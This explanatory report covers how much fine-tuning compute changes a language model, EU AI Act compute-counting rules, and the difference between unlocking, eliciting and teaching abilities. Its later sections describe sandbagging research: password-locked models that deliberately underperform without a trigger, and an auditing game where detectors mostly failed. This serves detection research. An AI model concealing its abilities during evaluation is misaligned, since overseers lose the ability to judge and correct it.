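# How Much Capability Small Amounts of Fine-Tuning Compute Can Add or Remove

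## Pretraining, fine-tuning and the question of when a derivative is new

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model after pretraining, its first and usually largest training run. Companies fine-tune models to give them a specialism or a house style. AI laboratories do it to make models reason better or refuse dangerous requests, and anyone with a copy of a model can fine-tune it to undo those refusals. Some runs use a few millionths of the computation that went into the original model, while a few use more than half. A model made by altering an existing one is a derivative. Regulators, especially in the European Union, have had to decide how much alteration turns a derivative into a new model, with a new party responsible for it.

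### Making a language model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used in a fixed pattern of calculations. Nearly all of them are weights, which set how strongly one unit of the network acts on the next, and people use the two words almost interchangeably. A "32B" model has 32 billion parameters. The model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It takes a run of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write a sentence, software picks a next token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the calculation again.

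A model starts with random parameters and produces gibberish. During pretraining, software feeds it text from a vast collection, compares its predictions with the actual next tokens, and adjusts each parameter slightly to make those tokens more likely. After trillions of tokens, the model has picked up grammar, facts and a good deal of skill, because all of these help with prediction. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model at this stage as generally not yet suited to practical applications. Given a question, it may well produce more questions instead of an answer, since many web pages contain lists of questions.

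Developers measure the work of training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The count is a total for the whole run, and people often confuse it with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, which would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its rated speed. The total for a training run grows with the number of parameters and the number of tokens.

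The stages after pretraining are all fine-tuning in the broad sense, though developers often call them post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. Training works as it does in pretraining (predict the next token, adjust the weights), but uses a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) credits this stage with encouraging traits such as following instructions.

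Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave as its developer intends. Some of it is supervised fine-tuning on examples of refusals. Much of the rest relies on people comparing two answers and marking the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes it, a separate network learns from those comparisons to score answers, and training then pushes the model towards answers with higher scores. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, leaves out the scoring network and trains the model on the compared pairs themselves. With both methods, the tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of French and chemistry, rather than in a separate component that someone could lock, so later training can change it.

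Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suits problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass tests. The model generates several attempts at a problem, called rollouts. The checking program rewards the correct ones, and the training software adjusts the weights to make whatever led to a reward more likely, so nobody has to supply a worked solution. The drawback is that the model must write out all its attempts, which can be long. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) therefore divides the process into two workloads, a generator that produces the rollouts and a trainer that updates the weights. Developers rely on this method to build reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

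Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published an unusually full account of one such pipeline, at the Allen Institute for AI. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, it ran as follows. (A GPU is the type of chip that does the arithmetic.)

| Stage | Training material | Time and hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text | About 9.5 days on 512 GPUs, then 35 days on 1,024 |
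| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens per run, richer in mathematics, code and question-answering | About 1.5 days, as two parallel runs on 512 GPUs each |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens, including many long documents | About a day on 1,024 GPUs |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers with the reasoning written out | 36 hours for four parallel trial runs on 256 GPUs each, then 12 hours of checks |
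| Preference training (DPO) | Pairs of better and worse answers | About 18 hours for a set of trial runs on 64 GPUs each, but several days in practice |
| Reinforcement learning | Hard prompts, many with checkable answers | About 5 days |

The sequence took about 56 days, and Ettinger and colleagues estimate that it cost $2.75 million at two dollars per GPU-hour. Everything after the long-context stage took about nine of those days, or 16%, but the 56 days include repeated trials, crashes and a lot of testing. Each of the four supervised runs used about 1% of the GPU time that pretraining had taken. The share is similarly small when measured in tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training for the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, which is less than 1% of the 5.93 trillion used to pretrain the smaller 7B model. So even for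 one well-documented model, the size of the fine-tuning depends a good deal on what one counts.

### Why open weights let anyone carry on

Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. Anyone who has the file can continue training the model on more text, just as the developer did from one stage to the next. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Some also let customers fine-tune it there, but the developer still holds the weights and can see what the customer trains on.

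An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones, so the public has a strong starting point. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers cannot recall these models after release, their safeguards are easier to remove, and people can run them where no one is monitoring.

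Ettinger and colleagues distinguish their "fully open" release, which includes the training data and intermediate versions of the model, from the more common practice of publishing only the final weights. Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, for example, has no public version from before its post-training, so anyone who fine-tunes it starts with a model that already reasons and chats. The base model of a fine-tuning run is the model it starts from, whether that model has only been pretrained or has already been trained as an assistant.

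*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) offers a useful working definition of a derivative, which is a model whose makers took another model's weights and trained them further, compressed them or merged them with others. Using the same architecture or code does not make a model derived. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions an everyday case, in which someone trains a general-purpose model further on a large collection of radiological images. A hospital group could do this with a downloaded model. The resulting model would be better at reading scans, but nearly all its other capabilities would come from the original model, whose developer the group may never have dealt with.

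### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and distillation

Full fine-tuning can adjust every parameter, so it can change the model the most. It also needs the most memory, because the software must store each parameter, its current adjustment and some record of earlier adjustments. Fine-tuning a model with tens of billions of parameters this way usually takes several high-end GPUs working together.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Each layer's weights are stored in large grids of numbers, or matrices. For each matrix it adapts, LoRA learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a "rank" of 16, the two thin matrices measure 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096 and together hold about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026)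 note in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that training less than 1% of a model's parameters typically brings large gains on the target task. They fine-tuned four models of one to eight billion parameters on five harmless datasets with several LoRA settings, all on a single rented A100. LoRA reduces computation much less than it reduces the number of trained parameters, because every training example still has to pass through the whole model.

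In those experiments, some of the models trained on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions also began to answer unrelated safety questions with a single character, and the automated judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Narrow fine-tuning can therefore change behaviour that nobody meant to change, and can also make the automated test for such changes less reliable.

In distillation, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually larger and stronger, and picks up some of the teacher's skill by imitation. The *International AI Safety Report* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. It also notes that distillation cannot push the frontier forward by itself because it needs an existing teacher, though it can spread frontier abilities quickly, even from closed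 models. The student inherits no weights from its teacher, so on the definition above it is a derivative of its own base model, even if most of its new skill came from the teacher. The student's run may need very little compute because someone else has already trained the teacher.

### Compute as a test of newness

Regulators took an interest in training compute because it roughly indicates what a model can do. Heim and Koessler reason that more compute goes with lower prediction error, which tends to go with greater capability, which in turn tends to bring greater risk. Each of these relationships is loose, and they call compute a very crude proxy for risk. Its appeal is practical, because a developer can estimate it before training begins and an outsider such as a cloud provider can verify it without seeing the data or the model's design.

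The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that, under the European Union's AI Act, the authorities presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches the most advanced models in capability, and its provider takes on extra duties to assess and reduce risk. A thousand A100s running at their rated speed would need a year to perform that many operations. Real training runs fall well short of rated speed (Ettinger and colleagues reached about 41% on newer chips), so a more realistic estimate is 2,500 A100s for a year. In the United States, a 2023 executive order, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold ten times as high.

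If compute indicates how capable a model is, then additional compute is a natural indicator of how far a derivative has moved from its base. The AI Act leaves room for such a test. Its recitals acknowledge that a model may be fine-tuned into a new one, but *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) observes that it remains uncertain how much change is enough. The obvious candidate is the compute fraction, which is the compute of the fine-tuning run divided by the training compute of the base model. It is a single number, adjusts for the size of the model, and fits the common-sense idea that someone who has put in a third as much work as the original developer has probably made something different.

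The European Commission's guidelines (2025) adopted this idea as an indicative criterion. Under it, an organisation that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model, with its own legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Some developers already calculate training compute as the guidelines suggest. *Thomson* (2026), for example, uses their hardware-based method to break down the training compute of a family of models built through continued pretraining, preference training and reinforcement learning.

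A small fine-tuning run can change a model a great deal. Heim and Koessler found in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of pretraining compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. Yet they also reported that improvements made after pretraining could help as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. That estimate covers other techniques besides fine-tuning, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. They concluded that regulators should count only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning adds so little to the total, and should test models to catch the added capability. This conclusion is in tension with any rule that uses the ratio of fine-tuning compute to pretraining compute to decide whether a derivative is a new model.

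Olmo 3 is a more recent example. Before any post-training, the 32B model scored 43.8% on the MATH set of competition problems. Olmo 3.1 Think, built on the same base with a further 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 GPUs, scored 96.2%. The gap does not cleanly measure what the training added, because Ettinger and colleagues tested the raw and finished models with different suites, and a model that can write pages of working has an advantage. Still, a user would easily tell the two models apart, and the difference came from a modest share of the total training.

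The fraction could also mislead in the opposite direction. An organisation might use a lot of compute to train a model further on text much like what it has already seen, and cross the threshold while adding little capability. What counts as a change is also debatable, since a short run may only bring out an ability that the original developer's pretraining had already produced.

Three kinds of experiment are relevant here. Some researchers have removed the safety training from open-weight models and recorded how little fine-tuning this took. Others have improved models' reasoning through reinforcement learning or small sets of worked examples, and a third group has added expertise in a field such as medicine. The results may support different conclusions. For example, a compute fraction might be useless for detecting a lost safeguard but still be a fair guide to how much new knowledge a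 model has gained.

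## How to count fine-tuning compute as a fraction of pretraining

For ordinary fine-tuning, the compute fraction is the number of fine-tuning tokens divided by the number of pretraining tokens, because most of the other terms cancel. LoRA changes this fraction less than one might expect. Reinforcement learning compute is harder to count because the model generates its own training data, and the European Commission's rules are unclear about how to count the compute used to generate it.

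### Six operations per parameter per token

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for every token. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes about 2 of these because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about 4. It uses 2 to carry the error signal back through the layers and 2 to compute how much each weight should change.

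For a model with P parameters trained on D tokens, the training compute C is therefore

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The European Commission gives this formula in the annex to its July 2025 guidelines and refers readers to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues on scaling laws. Full fine-tuning of the same model follows the same formula with the same P, so the fraction is

(6 × P × fine-tuning tokens) ÷ (6 × P × pretraining tokens) = fine-tuning tokens ÷ pretraining tokens

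The fraction can be calculated from token counts, without knowing the model's size or the type of chip. A token counts each time the model trains on it. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a model on 61 billion tokens 164 times, which the Commission counts as about 10 trillion training tokens. Prompts count as well as answers, because the model has to process both.

The formula leaves out attention, the part of the calculation in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. The Commission limits the formula to "large" models, which it defines as those with far more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. An 8-billion-parameter model would count as large even with an input of a billion tokens, so the condition does little to show when the omission matters. If someone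 fine-tunes on much longer documents than the original developer used, the token ratio will understate the true fraction.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so the relevant P is the number of parameters active for a given token. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025), an April draft, defined P this way. The July text that replaced it defines P as the total number of parameters and offers the formula only for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token, so putting the total into the formula would overstate its compute about tenfold. The error cancels in the ratio if the total is used for both fine-tuning and pretraining.

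### A worked example

Take a model with 8 billion parameters whose developer pretrained it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

Now suppose someone downloads the model and fine-tunes all its weights on 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, going through the set five times. The model trains on 5 million tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁶) = 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The fraction is 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, or one part in three million. In its sample calculations, the Commission assumes that an A100 chip has a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and achieves about half of that. On those assumptions, a single A100 would finish this fine-tuning run in 27 minutes and the pretraining in about 150 years.

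To reach a third of the pretraining compute, the same person would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens, the equivalent of a million runs of that size. That is nearly as much text as the Allen Institute used for the main pretraining stage of Olmo 3.

The fraction depends heavily on how long the original developer trained the model. If an equally large model had been pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens, a modifier would reach a third of its pretraining compute after 0.5 trillion. The 27-minute run would use the same compute as before, but the fraction would be ten times higher. Training length varies widely among the Commission's sample models. One has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, while another has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion. A third comes to 12 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 1.1 trillion for the larger. Even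 in FLOP, the smaller model has the higher threshold (about 4.3 × 10²² against 2.5 × 10²²).

The Commission says it chose a relative threshold to treat models equally regardless of parameter count. The ratio does this for two models trained on the same number of tokens, but it does not correct for differences in the amount of pretraining.

### Why LoRA costs about two thirds as much

Although LoRA often trains less than 1% as many weights as full fine-tuning, it saves only about a third of the compute.

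Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article from an AI company, contains the derivation. Consider one square matrix of weights with N rows and N columns, and count in multiply-adds, each of which is 2 FLOP. Full fine-tuning needs N² of them to compute the layer's output, N² to carry the error signal back, and N² to work out the change to each weight, for a total of 3N². LoRA still needs the first two, because the added weights can only learn if the frozen ones produce an output and pass the error signal back. It avoids only the calculation of changes to the frozen weights. In its place come two thin matrices, N by R and R by N, where R is the rank. Running and training both takes 6NR multiply-adds, so the cost relative to full fine-tuning is

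(2N² + 6NR) ÷ 3N² = 2/3 + 2R/N

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA with a rank of 16 uses 67.4% of the compute of full fine-tuning. At a rank of 256 the share rises to 79%, so the two-thirds rule holds only while the rank is small compared with the matrix's dimensions. As a rough guide, LoRA uses 4 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6, counting all of the model's parameters and not just the trained ones.

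Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go*, instead assume that the compute that depends on the frozen model amounts to 85% of a full update. They treat this figure as a setting in their accounting and don't derive it, so the two-thirds figure is better supported for the matrix arithmetic itself. The choice makes little difference to a small run. In the worked example, LoRA would reduce the fraction from 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ using the two-thirds figure, or to 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ using 85%.

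LoRA's larger savings are in memory. According to Thinking Machines, full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the same model, while LoRA needs only slightly more than running it. These memory savings make fine-tuning accessible to many more people but barely affect the FLOP count.

### Counting rollouts in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adds the cost of generating the rollouts. To produce a token the model only needs a forward pass, at about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training on that token then costs the usual 6. If the model generates G tokens and trains on T of them, the cost is

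C ≈ (2 × P × G) + (6 × P × T)

Dividing by 6 × P × D, where D is now the number of pretraining tokens, gives a fraction of (T + G/3) ÷ D. Each trained token counts as one pretraining token, and each generated token counts as a third of one.

When the developer trains once on everything the model writes, generation adds a third to the compute used for the updates. It adds much more when the developer discards most of the rollouts. Suppose the model makes 100 attempts of equal length and the developer trains once on 10 of them. Per parameter, and per token of attempt length, generation takes 2 × 100 = 200 FLOP and the updates take 6 × 10 = 60. The total is 260, more than four times the compute for the updates alone. With LoRA, the updates would take only about 40, and the total would be six times that.

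Developers have good reason to discard some rollouts. In a common form of this training, which Thinking Machines used, the model attempts each problem several times and the software compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt succeeds, or every attempt fails, each reward equals the average and the group contributes nothing to the update. Dropping such groups saves the compute needed to train on them, but not the compute already used to generate them. Some developers instead train on the same rollouts several times. With four passes over every rollout, generation adds only about 8% to the training compute.

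These runs can still use very little compute compared with pretraining. Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. If we assume for illustration that an attempt averaged 1,000 tokens, the model would have generated 320 million tokens. Generating them and training on all of them once would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is 85 times the compute of the 1,000-example run above, but 0.003% of the pretraining compute in the worked example.

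Grading answers with another model adds a third source of compute, so Wilhelm and Kao split the total into rollouts, updates and reward evaluation. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with LoRA, using either simple rules to score its answers or a 7-billion-parameter reward model to score the intermediate steps. In the runs with the highest observed training reward, updates made up about 72% of the compute with rule-based scoring and 44% with the reward model. The grader's size explains most of that difference. With 2 FLOP per parameter for each forward pass and their 85% setting for the updates, the formulas give 72% and 43%. Wilhelm and Kao intend their estimates for relative comparisons and do not model every hardware effect.

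A chip's running time is a poor guide to how many operations it performed during generation, because the model writes one token at a time and the chip often spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. Multiplying the hours spent on rollouts by the operations per second achieved in pretraining will probably overestimate the compute used.

### What the Commission counts

The European Commission defines training compute in two ways. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, it is the total compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". For a model with systemic risk, it is the cumulative compute used to train the model. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training compute is above 10²⁵ FLOP, and developers must also use the cumulative figure to determine whether a model is in that category.

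The Commission does not explain the direct definition further. The definition is in paragraph 118, but in the text the Commission approved, the passage on the one-third criterion refers readers to paragraph 115, which concerns enforcement dates. For the cumulative total, the Commission's general rule is that providers should include all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, and it lists several specific cases.

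| Compute spent on | In the cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training the separate models whose weights a developer merges or averages into one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Not required |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | Not required |
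| Training a reward model or another auxiliary model | Not required |
| Testing the model, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave | Not required |
| Research that helps only through lessons learnt by people | Not required |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Not required |

The Commission's example of discarded data is a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The developer must count the compute used to generate all 100, because finding the best 10 required generating the rest.

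Excluding the teacher's training compute greatly lowers the count. If the 1,000 examples in the worked example came from a 400-billion-parameter teacher, its developer might have used perhaps 10²⁵ FLOP or more to train it, none of which would count towards the student. Under the cumulative definition, the forward passes that generated the examples do count, unless the examples are public. Generating a million tokens would take the teacher 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10⁶ = 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, more than three times the compute needed to train the student on them. Under the direct definition, the student's own 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP would probably be the whole count.

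The Commission excludes the compute used to train reward models but does not mention the compute used to run them. In the experiments by Wilhelm and Kao, running the larger grader took more compute than generating the answers. Under the general rule that compute counts if it contributes to a model's capabilities, the compute used for grading probably belongs in the cumulative total, because the grades determine what the model learns.

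Providers can choose how to estimate their compute, and the Commission describes two methods. The first multiplies the number of chips, the time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the average share of that speed achieved. The second uses the model's design to count the operations in each pass, and the 6 × P × D formula is a shortcut for this. With either method, providers must count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Training at lower precision may finish sooner on the same chips, but it does not reduce the count.

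Estimating compute from both the formula and GPU-hours provides a check. In the April draft, the European Commission did this for a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens. The formula gave 1.98 × 10²² FLOP, and about 35,000 GPU-hours at 56% of peak speed gave 2.1 × 10²². In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) discuss checking whether the two methods agree as one possible way to verify what developers declare. They also point out that compute is harder to estimate for complex architectures.

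The Commission accepts an estimate if the provider's best judgement is that the true value lies within 30% of the reported figure. This is precise enough for most fine-tuning, where the fraction may be as small as one three-millionth, far below the threshold of one third. Near the threshold, however, a reported fraction of 33% could correspond to a true value anywhere from 18% to 62% if the estimates for the modification and the original model are off by up to 30% in opposite directions. A modifier who applied the 6 × P × D formula to a LoRA run would fall just outside the accepted margin, because they would report 6 FLOP per parameter where about 4 was correct, an error of roughly 33% of the reported figure.

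The European Commission's April draft was stricter on precision, presuming approximations to be valid if they changed the result by less than 5%. It also proposed a fixed threshold of roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for modifying an ordinary general-purpose model. The 8-billion-parameter model would have reached that threshold after about 60 billion tokens of full fine-tuning, compared with 5 trillion under the final criterion.

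### Where the rules on rollouts are unclear

The Commission's rules for counting compute do not mention rollouts, but the cumulative definition seems to cover them. A rollout is text that a model generates for use in training, so it resembles synthetic data, and the example of generating 100 samples and keeping 10 involves the same kind of filtering. This suggests that a developer should count every rollout, including the discarded ones. Read literally, the exception for publicly accessible data might let a developer exclude rollouts by publishing them, but the Commission probably did not intend this.

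The direct definition applies to a typical downstream modifier. The model in the worked example took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, well below the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵. The direct definition is also the harder one to apply, because whether generating a rollout "directly" contributes to a parameter update is open to argument.

The compute used to generate rollouts arguably does not contribute directly to weight updates, because the weights change only when the software trains on the finished rollout. The Commission also treats compute that directly contributes to updates as one part of the cumulative total and deals with synthetic data generation separately, which suggests that generation falls outside the narrower definition.

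On the other hand, every step of reinforcement learning requires fresh attempts from the model. Even a discarded attempt may influence the update, since its reward can go into the group average used to score the others. Supervised training on a stored set of synthetic examples has no equivalent. A compromise would be to count the compute used to generate the attempts that the developer keeps, but not the discarded ones.

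The choice could determine who counts as a provider. Suppose a company fully fine-tunes the 8-billion-parameter model in a very large reinforcement learning run whose updates take 10²³ FLOP. All rollouts are the same length, and the company keeps one in ten and trains once on each rollout it keeps.

| Compute counted | FLOP | Fraction of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Updates only | 1.0 × 10²³ | 14% |
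| Updates and generation of the rollouts kept | 1.3 × 10²³ | 19% |
| Updates and generation of all rollouts | 4.3 × 10²³ | 60% |

The company is well below a third on the first two counts and far above it on the last. The 30% margin is too small to cover this gap, and the Commission introduced it for uncertain measurements rather than disagreement about what to measure. The same ambiguity affects the denominator if the original developer also used reinforcement learning, because counting its rollouts raises the original total and lowers the fraction.

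For models without systemic risk, the structure of the rules somewhat favors counting only the compute used for updates, but the wording allows either reading. The Commission's AI Office has since published an FAQ on these rules. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a summary by a digital policy project, lists compute thresholds and modified models among the topics but does not mention rollouts. The Commission expects providers to document the assumptions behind their estimates, so a modifier whose run is near the threshold could at least record the compute for updates and for generation separately.

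## Changing willingness, drawing out ability and teaching something new

A model that scores 20% on a test before fine-tuning and 70% afterwards may have changed in one of several ways. It may have been able to answer the questions before but refused to. It may have had the ability but not used it, for instance because it continued the list of questions instead of answering them. Or it may not have known the answers and learned them during fine-tuning. Teaching a model something new usually takes far more training than the other two changes, though people describe all three as adding capability.

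### Willingness, elicitation and acquisition

A change in willingness affects which requests a model will comply with. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to pick a lock, then explains it after a short fine-tuning run on examples of a model complying with requests. If none of the examples mentioned locks, the explanation must have come from earlier training.

Elicitation brings out an ability that the base model already has but does not normally show. For example, a base model may be able to translate French but fail to do so when asked. Acquisition adds knowledge or a skill that the base model lacks, such as the part numbers in a manufacturer's unpublished catalogue.

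The line between elicitation and acquisition depends on what it means for a model to have an ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, suggest an informal test. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and it possesses the capability if it would do so with some reasonable prompt. A reasonable prompt can't supply the ability itself, so it could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. Under this test, it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, since there may be a good prompt that nobody has found.

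The difference in compute comes mostly from how much information the training has to supply. To change willingness, the examples only have to shift a general habit of refusing. To draw out an ability, they only have to indicate which existing skill to use and in what format. To teach something new, training has to get the material itself into the weights, and models absorb it slowly. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford dissertation, calls learning new knowledge from small specialised collections after pretraining "highly data-inefficient". His remedy is to expand the collection into a much larger body of synthetic text and train on that, which also takes more compute. But a single new fact may take little compute to teach, and a hidden ability can take a lot to draw out with a poor method.

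*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a model with a hidden ability can have the same score before training as a model without it, so that score alone doesn't show whether fine-tuning elicits the ability or teaches it. The paper develops a measure from information theory to help distinguish the two.

Some simpler observations also help tell these cases apart. If a model refuses rather than giving wrong answers, and it handles harmless questions of similar difficulty, it is probably unwilling rather than unable. If a reasonable prompt produces good answers without any training, the model already has the ability. A score that jumps after a handful of examples and then levels off also suggests that training is drawing out an existing ability, especially if the examples came from a different subject. A few pages of worked code, for instance, cannot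 contain the solutions to thousands of unrelated programming problems. If training is teaching the model something new, the score should climb as the training covers more material, and improve mainly on that material.

### Password-locked models

These signs are hard to check on ordinary models because nobody knows for certain what hidden abilities they have. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Using the password, they could confirm that the ability was still there. The model's performance with the password also gave them an upper limit for judging attempts to recover the ability without it.

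In the programming experiment, the capable model was a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters and the weak one was Pythia-1B, with about 1 billion. The researchers also hid skill in mathematics, the ability to explain mistakes in code, and performance on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, mostly from GPT-4, repeating the same answers many times.

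On tasks that called for long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. Training on a single demonstration takes very little compute. If it is 1,000 tokens long and the model trains on it 100 times, the model processes 100,000 tokens, less than one part in a hundred million of the 15 trillion pretraining tokens in the earlier worked example.

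Abilities also came back in subjects that the demonstrations did not cover. Fine-tuning on one category of mathematics problems restored performance on the others, and the effect also carried over between mathematics and programming. Abilities often returned in other subjects even when each subject had its own password, although results varied between subjects on MMLU. This would be very unlikely if the demonstrations were teaching each subject from scratch.

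Recovery was incomplete in several cases. Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, lifted the locked models above Llama 7B's level but often left them far below the ceiling, no matter how many were used. On explaining mistakes in code, even training on the reference answers left a large gap. Greenblatt and colleagues think this is because the hidden skill came from further training on the model's own attempts, which had made the model better than imitating the reference answers could. Demonstrations from a subject that they had never locked were also not very effective.

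They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations. In one version, the model went through 50 rounds, making 640 attempts in each and training on the best 64. This recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is very bad at mathematics, and so produced few correct attempts to reward. This kind of training can therefore fail to bring out an ability that is present in the weights.

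The researchers had hidden the abilities by fine-tuning, which may be why fine-tuning could uncover them. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues built very small models for a toy task with chains of simple functions, and locked some of them from the start of training. The models locked from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock, but still only a small amount. A harder problem is that password-locked models may follow a simple rule such as "if there is no password, answer badly". Other models might hide an ability for more complicated reasons, and the ability might be less prominent, so the results could make elicitation look easier than it would be in practice.

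### Uncovering deliberate underperformance

Researchers have since used similar models to study sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest organised by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team tried to identify which models were sandbagging, using prompts, transcripts and measurements of the models' internal activity, but classified only one of the five correctly.

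The blue team did somewhat better once the rules allowed fine-tuning. For each test, they trained repeatedly on one successful transcript from a stronger model. One sandbagging model then scored higher than it did with the password. The team didn't have time to try the method on the tool-use test where the other model was sandbagging, but it worked there too when the researchers tried it after the contest.

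The results gave less clear evidence of which models were sandbagging. On a test of hacking skills, training on one transcript raised the second sandbagging model's score by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13, so the training had done more than undo the concealment. Honest models also improved. One gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, so the blue team kept suspecting it. Even with fine-tuning, the team classified only two of the five models correctly.

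Most of the models also became nearly unbeatable at noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) after one demonstration game. The opponent in this test always responded in the same way, so a model could win by repeating the demonstrated moves, even if it had no earlier skill at the game. A quick jump in score is good evidence of elicitation only if the test covers much more than the training examples do.

Taylor and colleagues also trained the models not to refuse requests, but this recovered none of the hidden performance. A model can be willing to attempt every question and still answer badly, which is a good reason to distinguish willingness from elicitation. Training on examples from other tests helped with the model that underperformed broadly, but not with the one that underperformed selectively. The red team made both sandbagging models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and Taylor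 and colleagues caution that sandbagging that arose another way might be harder to remove.

More recent work suggests that fine-tuning may not be necessary to recover a hidden ability. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) presents a method that changes a model's internal processing while it runs, without training it. The method matched fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On locked models released by another group, it closed 99% of the gap between locked and unlocked performance for one version of Mistral 7B, but only 44% for Gemma 2 9B. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) similarly targets particular components inside a model, though it describes supervised fine-tuning as the most widely adopted approach. An ability that comes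 back without any training must already have been in the weights, and the compute fraction is then zero.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Password-locked models show that fine-tuning can elicit abilities with little compute when someone has deliberately put those abilities in the model. A much broader claim is that ordinary fine-tuning is also mostly elicitation. In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) called this the superficial alignment hypothesis and proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, the training that turns it into an assistant, teaches it which formats to use with people.

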